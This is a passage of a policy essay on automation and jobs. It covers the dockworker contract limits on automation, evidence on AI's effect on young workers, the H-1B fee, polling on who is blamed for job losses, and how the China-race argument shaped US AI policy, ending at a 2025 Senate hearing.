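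The union came closest to joining the two arguments. Dennis Daggett accused "foreign-owned companies" of "systematically eliminating American jobs" and of crippling the country, and the union warned that automated equipment gives hackers more ways in. But that warning applied to automated equipment from any manufacturer.

The two sets of rules also restrict different things. The union contract allows a Chinese crane with an operator in the cab, but the Coast Guard's directives apply to it. The directives would not apply to a remotely operated Japanese crane, but the contract forbids it. Both the union and the Coast Guard disliked remote control, the union because it threatens jobs and the Coast Guard because an enemy might take control of the cranes.

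### Foreign ownership or bargaining power

In the port dispute, people blamed foreign companies while calling for limits on automation. In AI policy, people usually cite a foreign rival as a reason to avoid limits. GZERO Media noted that Trump was preparing a hands-off approach to AI while he attacked port automation. Nationalism seems to favor restricting machines when foreigners own the ones that replace American workers, but to favor faster development when foreign competitors might build better ones.

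Chaudoin and Mangini predict that people will more readily restrict automation developed abroad than automation developed in the United States. The union and Trump complained about foreign companies buying automation, not developing it, so their complaints are not clear support for the prediction. The Chinese cranes are closer to it, because foreign firms make them and the US government did restrict them. However, the government did so for security and trade reasons, and it was willing to suspend the tariff in exchange for a deal.

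Union bargaining power explains the contract better. The ILA won a ban on full automation in the previous contract, years before Trump's post. The new limits apply equally to American employers, and public port authorities run the container terminals at four of the ten largest American ports. Any terminal owner in New York or Savannah that ignored the union would face a strike, whether it was American or foreign.

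The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers, agreed to automated terminals in 2008. When it negotiated a new contract in 2023, it had little success in offsetting its earlier concessions, according to S&P Global. The East and West Coast unions made different choices about what to trade for higher pay and job security. Foreign ownership can't explain why the East Coast banned what the West Coast allowed, since Maersk is just as foreign in Los Angeles as it is in New York. Bargaining power alone can't explain it either, since the ILWU can also close ports.

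Blaming foreign companies probably did more to win over politicians. It let Trump oppose automation without attacking American companies, and Biden had already used it in the dispute over wages. Trump's support may have strengthened the union's position in the last month of talks, but employers had worked under most of the limits on automation for years, so it is hard to credit him with those limits.

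### The ports since the contract

The contract remains in force. Harold Daggett has since taken his campaign abroad, with foreign dockworkers as allies. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, he called for a worldwide alliance of unions to strike against companies that introduce or expand automation at any port, according to Spencer (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes the idea. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports that Australian dock unions are also resisting automation and AI. Relations with at least one foreign carrier may be improving. In October 2026 the ILA announced a "historic meeting" between the Daggetts and the leaders of MSC in Geneva.

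A West Coast dispute in November 2026, though not about automation, showed how much power a small group of port workers can have. About 250 watchmen, 2 percent of the workers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating a new contract. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). By November 20, the day their extended contract was due to expire, more than 110 trade associations were urging the two sides to settle.

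The tariff on Chinese cranes is still on hold. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*, reported that the administration had extended the suspension until January 9, 2027, while it continues trade talks with Beijing.

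## AI layoffs and the blame placed on foreign workers

A computer science graduate who can't find a first job may hear that either AI or foreign workers have taken the entry-level work. In orders on skilled-worker visas since September 2025, the Trump administration has blamed foreign workers and the companies that hire them. Most Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to polls. Both explanations cover many of the same missing jobs, so it matters how AI has affected employment so far.

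### What AI has done to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help automate. Software development and customer service rank high.

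Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

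Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is wider at ADP's clients than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version, called the diagnosis flawed. Higher interest rates are an obvious alternative cause, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar relative weakness in a national household survey,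 although the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. The bank separately surveyed about 7,000 firms, which expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

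In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. They could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. A separate Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

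Where researchers find an effect, it is mostly on hiring. The Bank of Canada traced most of the increase in unemployment risk in jobs exposed to AI to people taking longer to find work, and very little to layoffs or resignations. An Irish government report reached a similar conclusion, according to Gizmodo.

This makes blame harder to check than it was when a factory moved abroad. A graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether the job went to software, a worker abroad or a visa holder, or whether the employer stopped growing. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons. People can therefore wrongly blame AI, as well as foreigners, for job losses.

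### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers for several years, and technology companies use it heavily. On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), that barred people from entering the country on new H-1B visas unless their employer paid $100,000. The proclamation accuses employers of using the program "to replace, rather than supplement, American workers".

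The proclamation connects visas to layoffs by listing unnamed companies that cut jobs and also won approval to employ H-1B workers. One won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers in the 2025 fiscal year and announced more than 15,000 layoffs around the same time. Another has cut about 27,000 American workers since 2022 and won approval for more than 25,000 H-1B workers. The proclamation also cites unemployment rates of 6.1 percent among recent computer science graduates and 7.5 percent among recent computer engineering graduates, but it never mentions AI.

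These comparisons are weak evidence. Even if every approved worker at the first company had replaced an American, about two-thirds of its layoffs would need another explanation. Approvals also include renewals for existing employees, which the proclamation does not separate from new hires. A company can also cut its sales staff and hire engineers in the same year.

The payroll evidence doesn't fit the visa explanation well either. ADP counts everyone a firm employs in the United States, whatever their citizenship, so replacing a young American with a young visa holder in the same job would leave the count of young workers unchanged. The count would fall if the replacement were older or worked for an outsourcing firm outside the sample. But the gap between jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms, where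 H-1B workers are most common, and it broadly remains when they check for outsourcing. The timing also doesn't fit, because Congress has capped most new H-1B visas for private companies at 85,000 a year since the mid-2000s, long before young workers' prospects worsened.

H-1B hiring may still harm some American workers. The proclamation cites a 2017 study which estimated that, without foreign computer scientists, Americans' employment in the field would have been 6.1 to 10.8 percent higher in 2001. Workers who had to train their replacements also have good reason to blame the program. The study is a serious one, but it covers an earlier technology boom and doesn't explain why hiring slowed after 2022. The administration has probably blamed visas for more of the recent trouble than they caused, though AI didn't necessarily cause the rest.

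The fee also generally does not apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who make up a significant share of new H-1B workers (Pavithran 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). These students often compete with American graduates for the same first jobs, so exempting them limits how much the fee can help those graduates.

Federal agencies moved quickly to enforce the new policy. In September 2025 the Labor Department began Project Firewall, an enforcement drive that allows the labor secretary to certify investigations personally. Employers that break the rules may owe back wages and fines and temporarily lose access to the program, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). That October the immigration service began requiring proof of payment and wrote in its guidance that exceptions in the national interest should be "extraordinarily rare", according to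 the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In July 2026 the Labor Department opened a further investigation into visa fraud and illegally low wages, which Senator Banks's office welcomed in *Department of Labor Launches H-1B Fraud Investigation* (2026).

In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the Trump administration's $100,000 H-1B visa fee as an unlawful tax. On July 24 an appeals court refused to put that decision on hold, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. While the government's appeal continued, another court was considering a challenge from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

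Trump renewed the proclamation anyway on September 18, 2026. The extension runs to September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The administration has also proposed a regulation that would set a permanent fee of $103,265 for new visas under the annual cap.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (2026). It says that technology employers laid off between 800,000 and 1.3 million Americans from 2022 through 2026 while requesting H-1B visas for hundreds of thousands of workers. It also says that outsourcing firms later move much of the visa holders' work abroad. Like the proclamation, the order does not mention AI, although companies were by then openly linking layoffs to AI. The software firm Intuit, for example, had told staff in May that it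 would cut 17 percent of its workforce, partly to concentrate on AI.

The order directs agencies reviewing an employer's visa request to consider whether the employer has laid off comparable American workers in the past year or plans to. It does not distinguish layoffs by cause, so a company that replaced its support staff with software would face the same scrutiny as one that replaced them with visa holders. This could discourage some AI layoffs, but not at companies that need no foreign workers.

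### Taxing work sent abroad and counting jobs lost to AI

In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill aimed at foreign workers who stay abroad. His Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act would put a 25 percent tax on payments to foreign people or companies for services that benefit American consumers, and would bar companies from deducting those payments from their taxable income. A firm that paid a contractor in India $100,000 would owe $25,000 in tax and lose a deduction worth $21,000 at the 21 percent corporate rate, adding $46,000 to its costs. The proceeds would fund training and apprenticeships for Americans.

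The tax depends on where the worker is, so the firm would owe nothing if it replaced its Indian contractor with an American AI system. The bill would make foreign workers more expensive and give employers another reason to automate. It is close to the policy that Chaudoin and Mangini's model predicts an economic nationalist would choose, since it restricts foreign suppliers, leaves American machines untaxed and spends money on displaced workers.

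At least one outsourcing bill also covers AI. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego and the West Virginia Republican Jim Justice introduced in 2025, would require companies to tell callers where an agent is and whether they are talking to an AI system. It would also let callers ask for a person in the United States.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on AI and jobs that left out foreigners altogether. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill for the same reason. The department would publish the results.

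The bill's count of unfilled vacancies is its most useful part, because most of the evidence so far points to an effect on hiring. But the bill relies on employers to report what caused their decisions. A company that wants to impress investors might credit AI with cuts it was making anyway, and one that fears public anger might call an AI layoff a reorganization. The numbers would still be better than what the public has now, especially if researchers could compare them with payroll records.

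### Whom the public holds responsible

Americans increasingly expect AI to eliminate jobs. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024 (McClain and Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent.

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, completed in early June, in which 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Sixty-one percent of Democrats were worried, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. The parties differed in the same direction in Gallup's 2017 comparison of technology with immigration and offshoring.

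In Axios' *Youth poll*, 27 percent of 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The research firm Generation Lab conducted the poll from July 29 to August 4, 2026. Axios noted that research suggests a smaller share of job losses, but the poll also counts people who only know someone who lost a job. If one young worker in 200 had lost a job to AI, and every young person heard about the jobs of 60 other young workers, about a quarter of young people could correctly say they knew of a case.

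Still, some of them are probably mistaken. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, said of AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, may well be right that AI played a role in her recent job loss, but she told Reuters only that she suspected it.

How much worry people report also depends on how the question is worded. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* describes a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people in which 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52 percent were concerned that either would lose a job in that time for any reason. The second number should be at least as large as the first, because it should include everyone worried about losing a job to AI. Mentioning AI seems to have prompted some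 of the concern.

Blue Rose also found that 55 percent of respondents said technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be "held financially responsible" for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24 percent said the companies should profit as much as the free market allows. Trump voters favored holding companies responsible by 46 to 30 percent, and Harris voters by 64 to 18 percent.

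That is the clearest sign that people hold the makers of AI responsible, but the question is leading. It combines limiting profits with paying for lost jobs and assumes that AI eliminated the jobs. Blue Rose also tests how much political videos increase support for Democrats, and it presents its results as a case for economic populism.

In a May 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll, 2,064 adults were given a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI (CBS News, 2026). Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance medicine and make everyday tasks simpler. Believing that companies want to replace workers goes further than expecting a new technology to eliminate jobs, because it attributes intent to the companies.

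None of these polls reports a question that compares AI, immigration, trade and company decisions as causes of job losses. Gallup's 2017 question came closest but offered only two choices. A respondent who says that AI will cut jobs might also blame visa holders, and one who wants technology companies to pay might be angrier about their foreign hiring than about their software. A poll could measure this by asking people who have recently lost a job, or failed to find one, to divide the responsibility among the four causes. A random half of the sample could answer before reading that their employer had used AI, and the other half after.

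### Migrant workers, foreign rivals and the makers of AI

Available polls suggest that the public blames AI for job losses more directly than it blamed earlier machines. In 2016, almost nobody named automation as the country's most important problem. Ten years later, large majorities expect AI to take jobs, and many people suspect that AI companies want this to happen.

Companies have probably encouraged the change by speaking openly about using AI instead of hiring. The chairman of the accounting firm PwC said that it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people because it now had AI, and the heads of Shopify and Duolingo told staff to see whether AI could do the work before hiring anyone. Factory owners rarely announced that they had left a job unfilled because of a robot. AI's makers are also rich and famous, which makes them easier to blame than the makers of factory robots.

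But voters may still care less about AI than it appears from these numbers. In a Blue Rose poll on 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Most people worry about AI and jobs when a pollster asks about it, much as they did about automation in 2017, but they vote mainly on other issues.

The older habit of blaming foreigners survives more clearly in federal policy than in these polls. In its visa orders, the administration blames migrant workers and their employers for a hiring slump that AI may have partly caused. If AI is a large part of the cause, the orders fit the pattern of misattribution well. They might still win support, because a graduate without a job offer has little way of checking whether the claim is true.

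They do not blame a rival country, though. Most H-1B workers come from India, which American officials rarely describe as a US rival in AI, and neither the proclamation nor the 2026 order names China. Both do warn that abuse of the program puts American leadership in science and technology at risk. This resembles race framing, but the two documents use it to argue for keeping workers out, while people who want to race China usually call for building faster and often for recruiting the best engineers from anywhere. Anger at visa holders could make that recruiting harder. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and other heavy users of the program have moved to expand in India as the rules have tightened, according to Pavithran.

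There is little evidence from 2026 that losing work to AI makes Americans want to beat China in the AI race. In the Blue Rose survey, 58 percent of respondents prioritized helping displaced workers, while 20 percent prioritized helping American companies outcompete the world.

Economic nationalism does appear in what people want from the AI industry, even though the technology they are worried about is American. *NEW POLL* (2026), a Morning Consult survey commissioned by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, which campaigns for domestic industry, found that 69 percent of voters were concerned that AI threatened factory jobs. Seventy-three percent wanted data centers to use American-made materials.

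## How the China argument entered American AI policy

In the early 1980s, American politicians blamed Japan for layoffs in the car industry. Walter Mondale, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, told union audiences that the country had been "running up the white flag" on trade. He also backed a bill meant to shut out foreign-made cars, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Auto-Immunity*. In the same campaign he asked whether American children should grow up to "sweep up around Japanese computers". Mondale connected lost jobs with the fear of a foreign lead in technology, but he wanted protection for carmakers rather than funding for computer science.

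The push for money for computing research came from the Pentagon. In 1982 Robert Kahn, of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, to justify a research program costing up to $730 million. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the program, write that the argument about Japan "did most to sell the program on Capitol Hill", although Kahn and DARPA's director had less faith in it than in their other arguments. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 without producing the thinking machines it had promised, and the Japanese project missed many of its goals too. The complaint about layoffs and the case for a computing program therefore came mostly from different people. Congress heard both arguments, and its members were worried about Japan's economic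 strength in general.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's cabinet published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

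Mark Zuckerberg used China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. DARPA had used Japan as an argument for research money rather than for less regulation.

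The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the case at length in 2021, writing that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In Transformer's account, neither the commission nor Altman nor Zuckerberg blamed China for lost jobs.

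In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lead nobody could reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI systems become good enough to do AI research, which speeds up progress. The leader's systems then improve faster than the rival's, so a small lead grows. Eventually the leader can design weapons that would disable the rival's defenses, perhaps including its nuclear forces, while suffering little harm itself.

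Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its AI starts doing research ten times as fast as people can. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress. On these assumptions, even a short delay could decide the contest. But this holds only if China cannot copy the leader's methods in the meantime. Abiri thinks it could, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. That happened before AI was doing most of its own research, so it does not show what would happen afterward.

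Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the administration's thinking to Axios just before leaving office in January 2025. The Axios reporters wrote that "every background conversation" with Biden's top officials came back to China. Sullivan listed mass job losses among the dangers of handling AI badly, along with the spread of lethal weapons and misinformation. He described the job losses as something AI might do to American workers and did not blame China for them.

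Biden's officials adopted AI safety rules while competing with China. They issued the chip controls and, a year later, an executive order on AI safety. The controls also burdened American companies, which lost sales. Regulation increased in those years even as officials framed AI as a race, which counts against the idea that race framing must always crowd out safety rules.

### The argument against rules, 2023 to 2025

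The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay in 2023 opposing AI safety regulation. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He also denied that AI would cause lasting unemployment and dismissed the worry about outsourcing in the 2000s as an earlier panic, so he was very unlikely to be drawing on resentment about jobs lost to China.

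In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Seven years earlier, Altman had told officials that China had such a project.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post the day after Trump's second inauguration that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A linked letter warned of China's growing abilities and set out a five-point plan. Wang had a commercial interest in the subject, since Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Transformer's account of the letter includes no claim that China was to blame for job losses.

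The day before Wang's advertisement appeared, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best American ones. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the revocation was right because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". That March, OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for a national AI plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times, by the publication Transformer's count, and used the rivalry to argue for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

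The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan includes removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centers faster, and increasing government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also directs agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

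Unlike most of the earlier statements, the plan has a section on workers. It promises to study how AI affects employment and to help retrain people whom AI displaces. The administration therefore presented AI both as a technology the country must lead in and as something that could displace American workers, but it did not blame China for the displacement. The plan also funds research on testing AI systems and understanding how they work, so safety remained a concern, though the administration preferred research to binding rules.

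The plan treats the race as something a country can win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes this, on the grounds that neither country can achieve real dominance in technology. Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. That is a contest for customers and can go on indefinitely. It gives much less reason to hurry than the dominance doctrine does, because a company that loses customers this year can win them back later.

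### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the idea of China being in a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete in AI, but he argues that China is not trying to reach AGI first in order to dominate the world.

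In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and that most of their influential policy advisers doubt it is close. The government has instead pushed companies to adopt AI, hoping to move the economy away from cheap exports. It has also been working on AI laws and safety, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is among American companies.

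Evidence from 2026 mostly supports those who doubt that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power, as a state effort to build AGI would require. Chinese companies also have much less money to pursue AGI than their American rivals. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

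Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) add that neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips if it believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world.

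However, these accounts are not independent of one another. Transformer's article is largely based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. All of them depend mainly on China's public statements and actions. A secret program would not appear in a five-year plan, although very large data centers are hard to hide.

Those who see a real contest point to chips, models and military use. Mark Kennedy, a former Republican congressman, described a "contest of systems" in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, an April 2025 speech. He cited Chinese laws that make firms share sensitive data with the state, and "civil-military fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Abiri notes that President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that same month that AI was a strategic technology. Alibaba's chief executive has said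 that AGI is now the company's main goal.

China is also better equipped to use AI than its modest spending on AGI might suggest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by an Australian research institute and accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. It produces about half of the world's AI researchers, and each year it adds more electricity capacity than all other countries combined. Chinese companies lead in open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

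In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection that China isn't trying to build AGI. He argued that China would have a clear path to competing once its leaders recognized AGI's importance. On this view, Chinese documents that ignore AGI offer only temporary reassurance.

Chinese restraint may also be partly a result of the American controls. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that China's focus on adopting AI suits its advantages, including a strong industrial base and plenty of data. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese labs would be foolish to rely entirely on building ever-larger models. Supporters of the controls can therefore accept most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence and argue that it shows the controls are working. The loosened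 rules are a partial test of this argument. If China gets many more good chips and still uses them mainly in industry, a shortage was not the main reason for its restraint.

China is clearly competing hard in robots, open models and industrial uses of AI, and its military wants the technology too. But the evidence that it is racing to superintelligence is weak. Americans often cite Chinese success in robots or open models as proof of a race to AGI. A lead in factory robots matters for jobs and trade, but it doesn't show that a few months' delay to test a new American model would be disastrous.

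Describing AI development as a race could help create one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that such talk encourages each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile moves. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Yet researchers from the two countries have stayed in contact. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of dialogue since 2019, China Focus reports, and American and Chinese researchers met at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI.

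### Security policy, lobbying or resentment

The three main explanations for how the China argument took hold in Washington are that officials feared for national security, that companies promoted the idea for profit, and that politicians and voters carried over their anger about jobs lost in the China shock.

The chip controls are the best evidence that the security motive was genuine, because an administration that only wanted to please technology companies would not have stopped them from selling their most valuable products to a huge market. Nvidia called the controls "misguided". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, also finds that security thinking largely drives the Cold War comparison, because officials see AI's military uses as vital. Critics in the same literature say the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial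 interests.

Lobbying explains the flexibility of the China argument better than an assessment of China does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites competition with China as a reason to tighten chip controls. Nvidia cites it as a reason to loosen them, saying that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. OpenAI has cited it on copyright. An argument based only on an assessment of China should rule out some policies, but companies have used this one to support whatever they already wanted.

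Officials also changed what they meant by winning the AI race after people with different business ties entered the White House. In October 2025, Phenomenal World described how the agreement that security came before chip sales was breaking down as American technology companies looked abroad for growth. Several of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was near, which gave officials less reason to deny China chips.

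Lobbying is hard to separate from security policy because the same people often did both. Schmidt, who ran the security commission, had made his fortune at Google. After warning about China, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centers. These financial interests don't prove that either man's views were insincere. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded two of the research centers that shaped Biden's policy and had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. Under a new name, it is also Transformer's main funder.

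Resentment over lost jobs is the least supported explanation for the framing. As far as accounts of them show, none of the main statements from 2017 to 2025 blamed China for lost jobs. Sullivan and the 2025 plan described job losses as a possible effect of AI, and Andreessen denied that such losses would last. Company leaders appealed to the national interest in the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). But Altman tied American values to small businesses, not to factory workers. The United States also raced the Soviet Union into space without any dispute over imports, so a country can see technology as a contest without having a trade grievance.

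That leaves open whether resentment made people more willing to accept the idea. Vice President JD Vance may be today's closest counterpart to Mondale. At the 2024 Republican convention, he blamed a trade deal with China for destroying American factory jobs. In Paris the following February, he warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian governments were using stolen AI against other countries. His career fits all three explanations, so it can't show which of them mattered. He was a senator from Ohio, which had lost many factory jobs, and he now helps make security policy. He also once worked for an investment firm owned by Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign.

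Congress would be a better place to look, because its members differ in the districts they represent, the committees they sit on and the donors they depend on. Researchers could collect what members have said about AI since 2017 and count how often they mention a race with China. The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Who should talk most about the race | When they should start |
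|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Members of the armed services and intelligence committees | After news about China, such as the 2017 plan or DeepSeek's R1 |
| Company lobbying | Members with the most money from, and meetings with, AI companies | After those contacts, especially when a rule threatens the companies |
| Resentment over trade | Members whose districts lost the most jobs to Chinese imports | Soon after AI became a China issue, whatever the companies did |

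Researchers could make the last of these comparisons using the measure of import exposure that Autor and colleagues developed. They would normally compare members of the same party, since Republicans may talk more about China whatever their districts are like. But Chinese competition helped conservative Republicans win some of those seats, so comparing only within parties would hide part of the effect of trade, while ignoring party would attribute to trade some differences that have other causes. Researchers could reduce the problem by controlling for the party that held each district before 2000, when most of the job losses had not yet happened.

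Company records would help show whether executives believed what they told Washington. If a firm warned senators that China was months from overtaking it while telling its board that no Chinese lab was close, that would suggest salesmanship. If it gave both audiences the same forecast, its fear was probably real, even if it was also convenient. Intelligence reports could similarly expose officials who publicly warned of a race while being told that China was mainly interested in factories and economic growth.

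## The fight over state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, arguing that differing state rules would help China. Using federal law to block or override state laws on the same subject is called preemption. This attempt is the best test so far of whether presenting AI as a race with China crowds out safety regulation, because senators had to vote on it.

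Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so most of the rules in force came from the states. They had nearly 100 AI laws and almost 1,000 pending proposals, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Many of the laws covered particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video), and few dealt with the dangers of the most advanced systems.

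### The "Winning the AI Race" hearing

At a hearing on May 8, 2025, called "Winning the AI Race", Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz said the country could keep to its tradition of light regulation or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". He cited the early internet as a model, saying that in 1998 Congress barred states from taxing it for ten years and a boom followed. The original bar actually ran for three years, though Congress kept extending it and eventually made it permanent. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the four witnesses, all technology executives, whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" for the states. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wasn't sure what that meant but liked the idea of a single, light-touch federal approach.

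Lima-Strong's transcript covers the whole hearing. Seven of the ten Republicans and three of the twelve Democrats who spoke named China, its ruling party or a Chinese company. The table sorts these ten senators by how each mainly used China in their arguments.

| How China appears | Senators |
|---|---|
| A reason to avoid rules on AI | Cruz, Lummis, Sheehy (Republicans) |
| A reason to loosen permit rules for power plants | Budd (Republican) |
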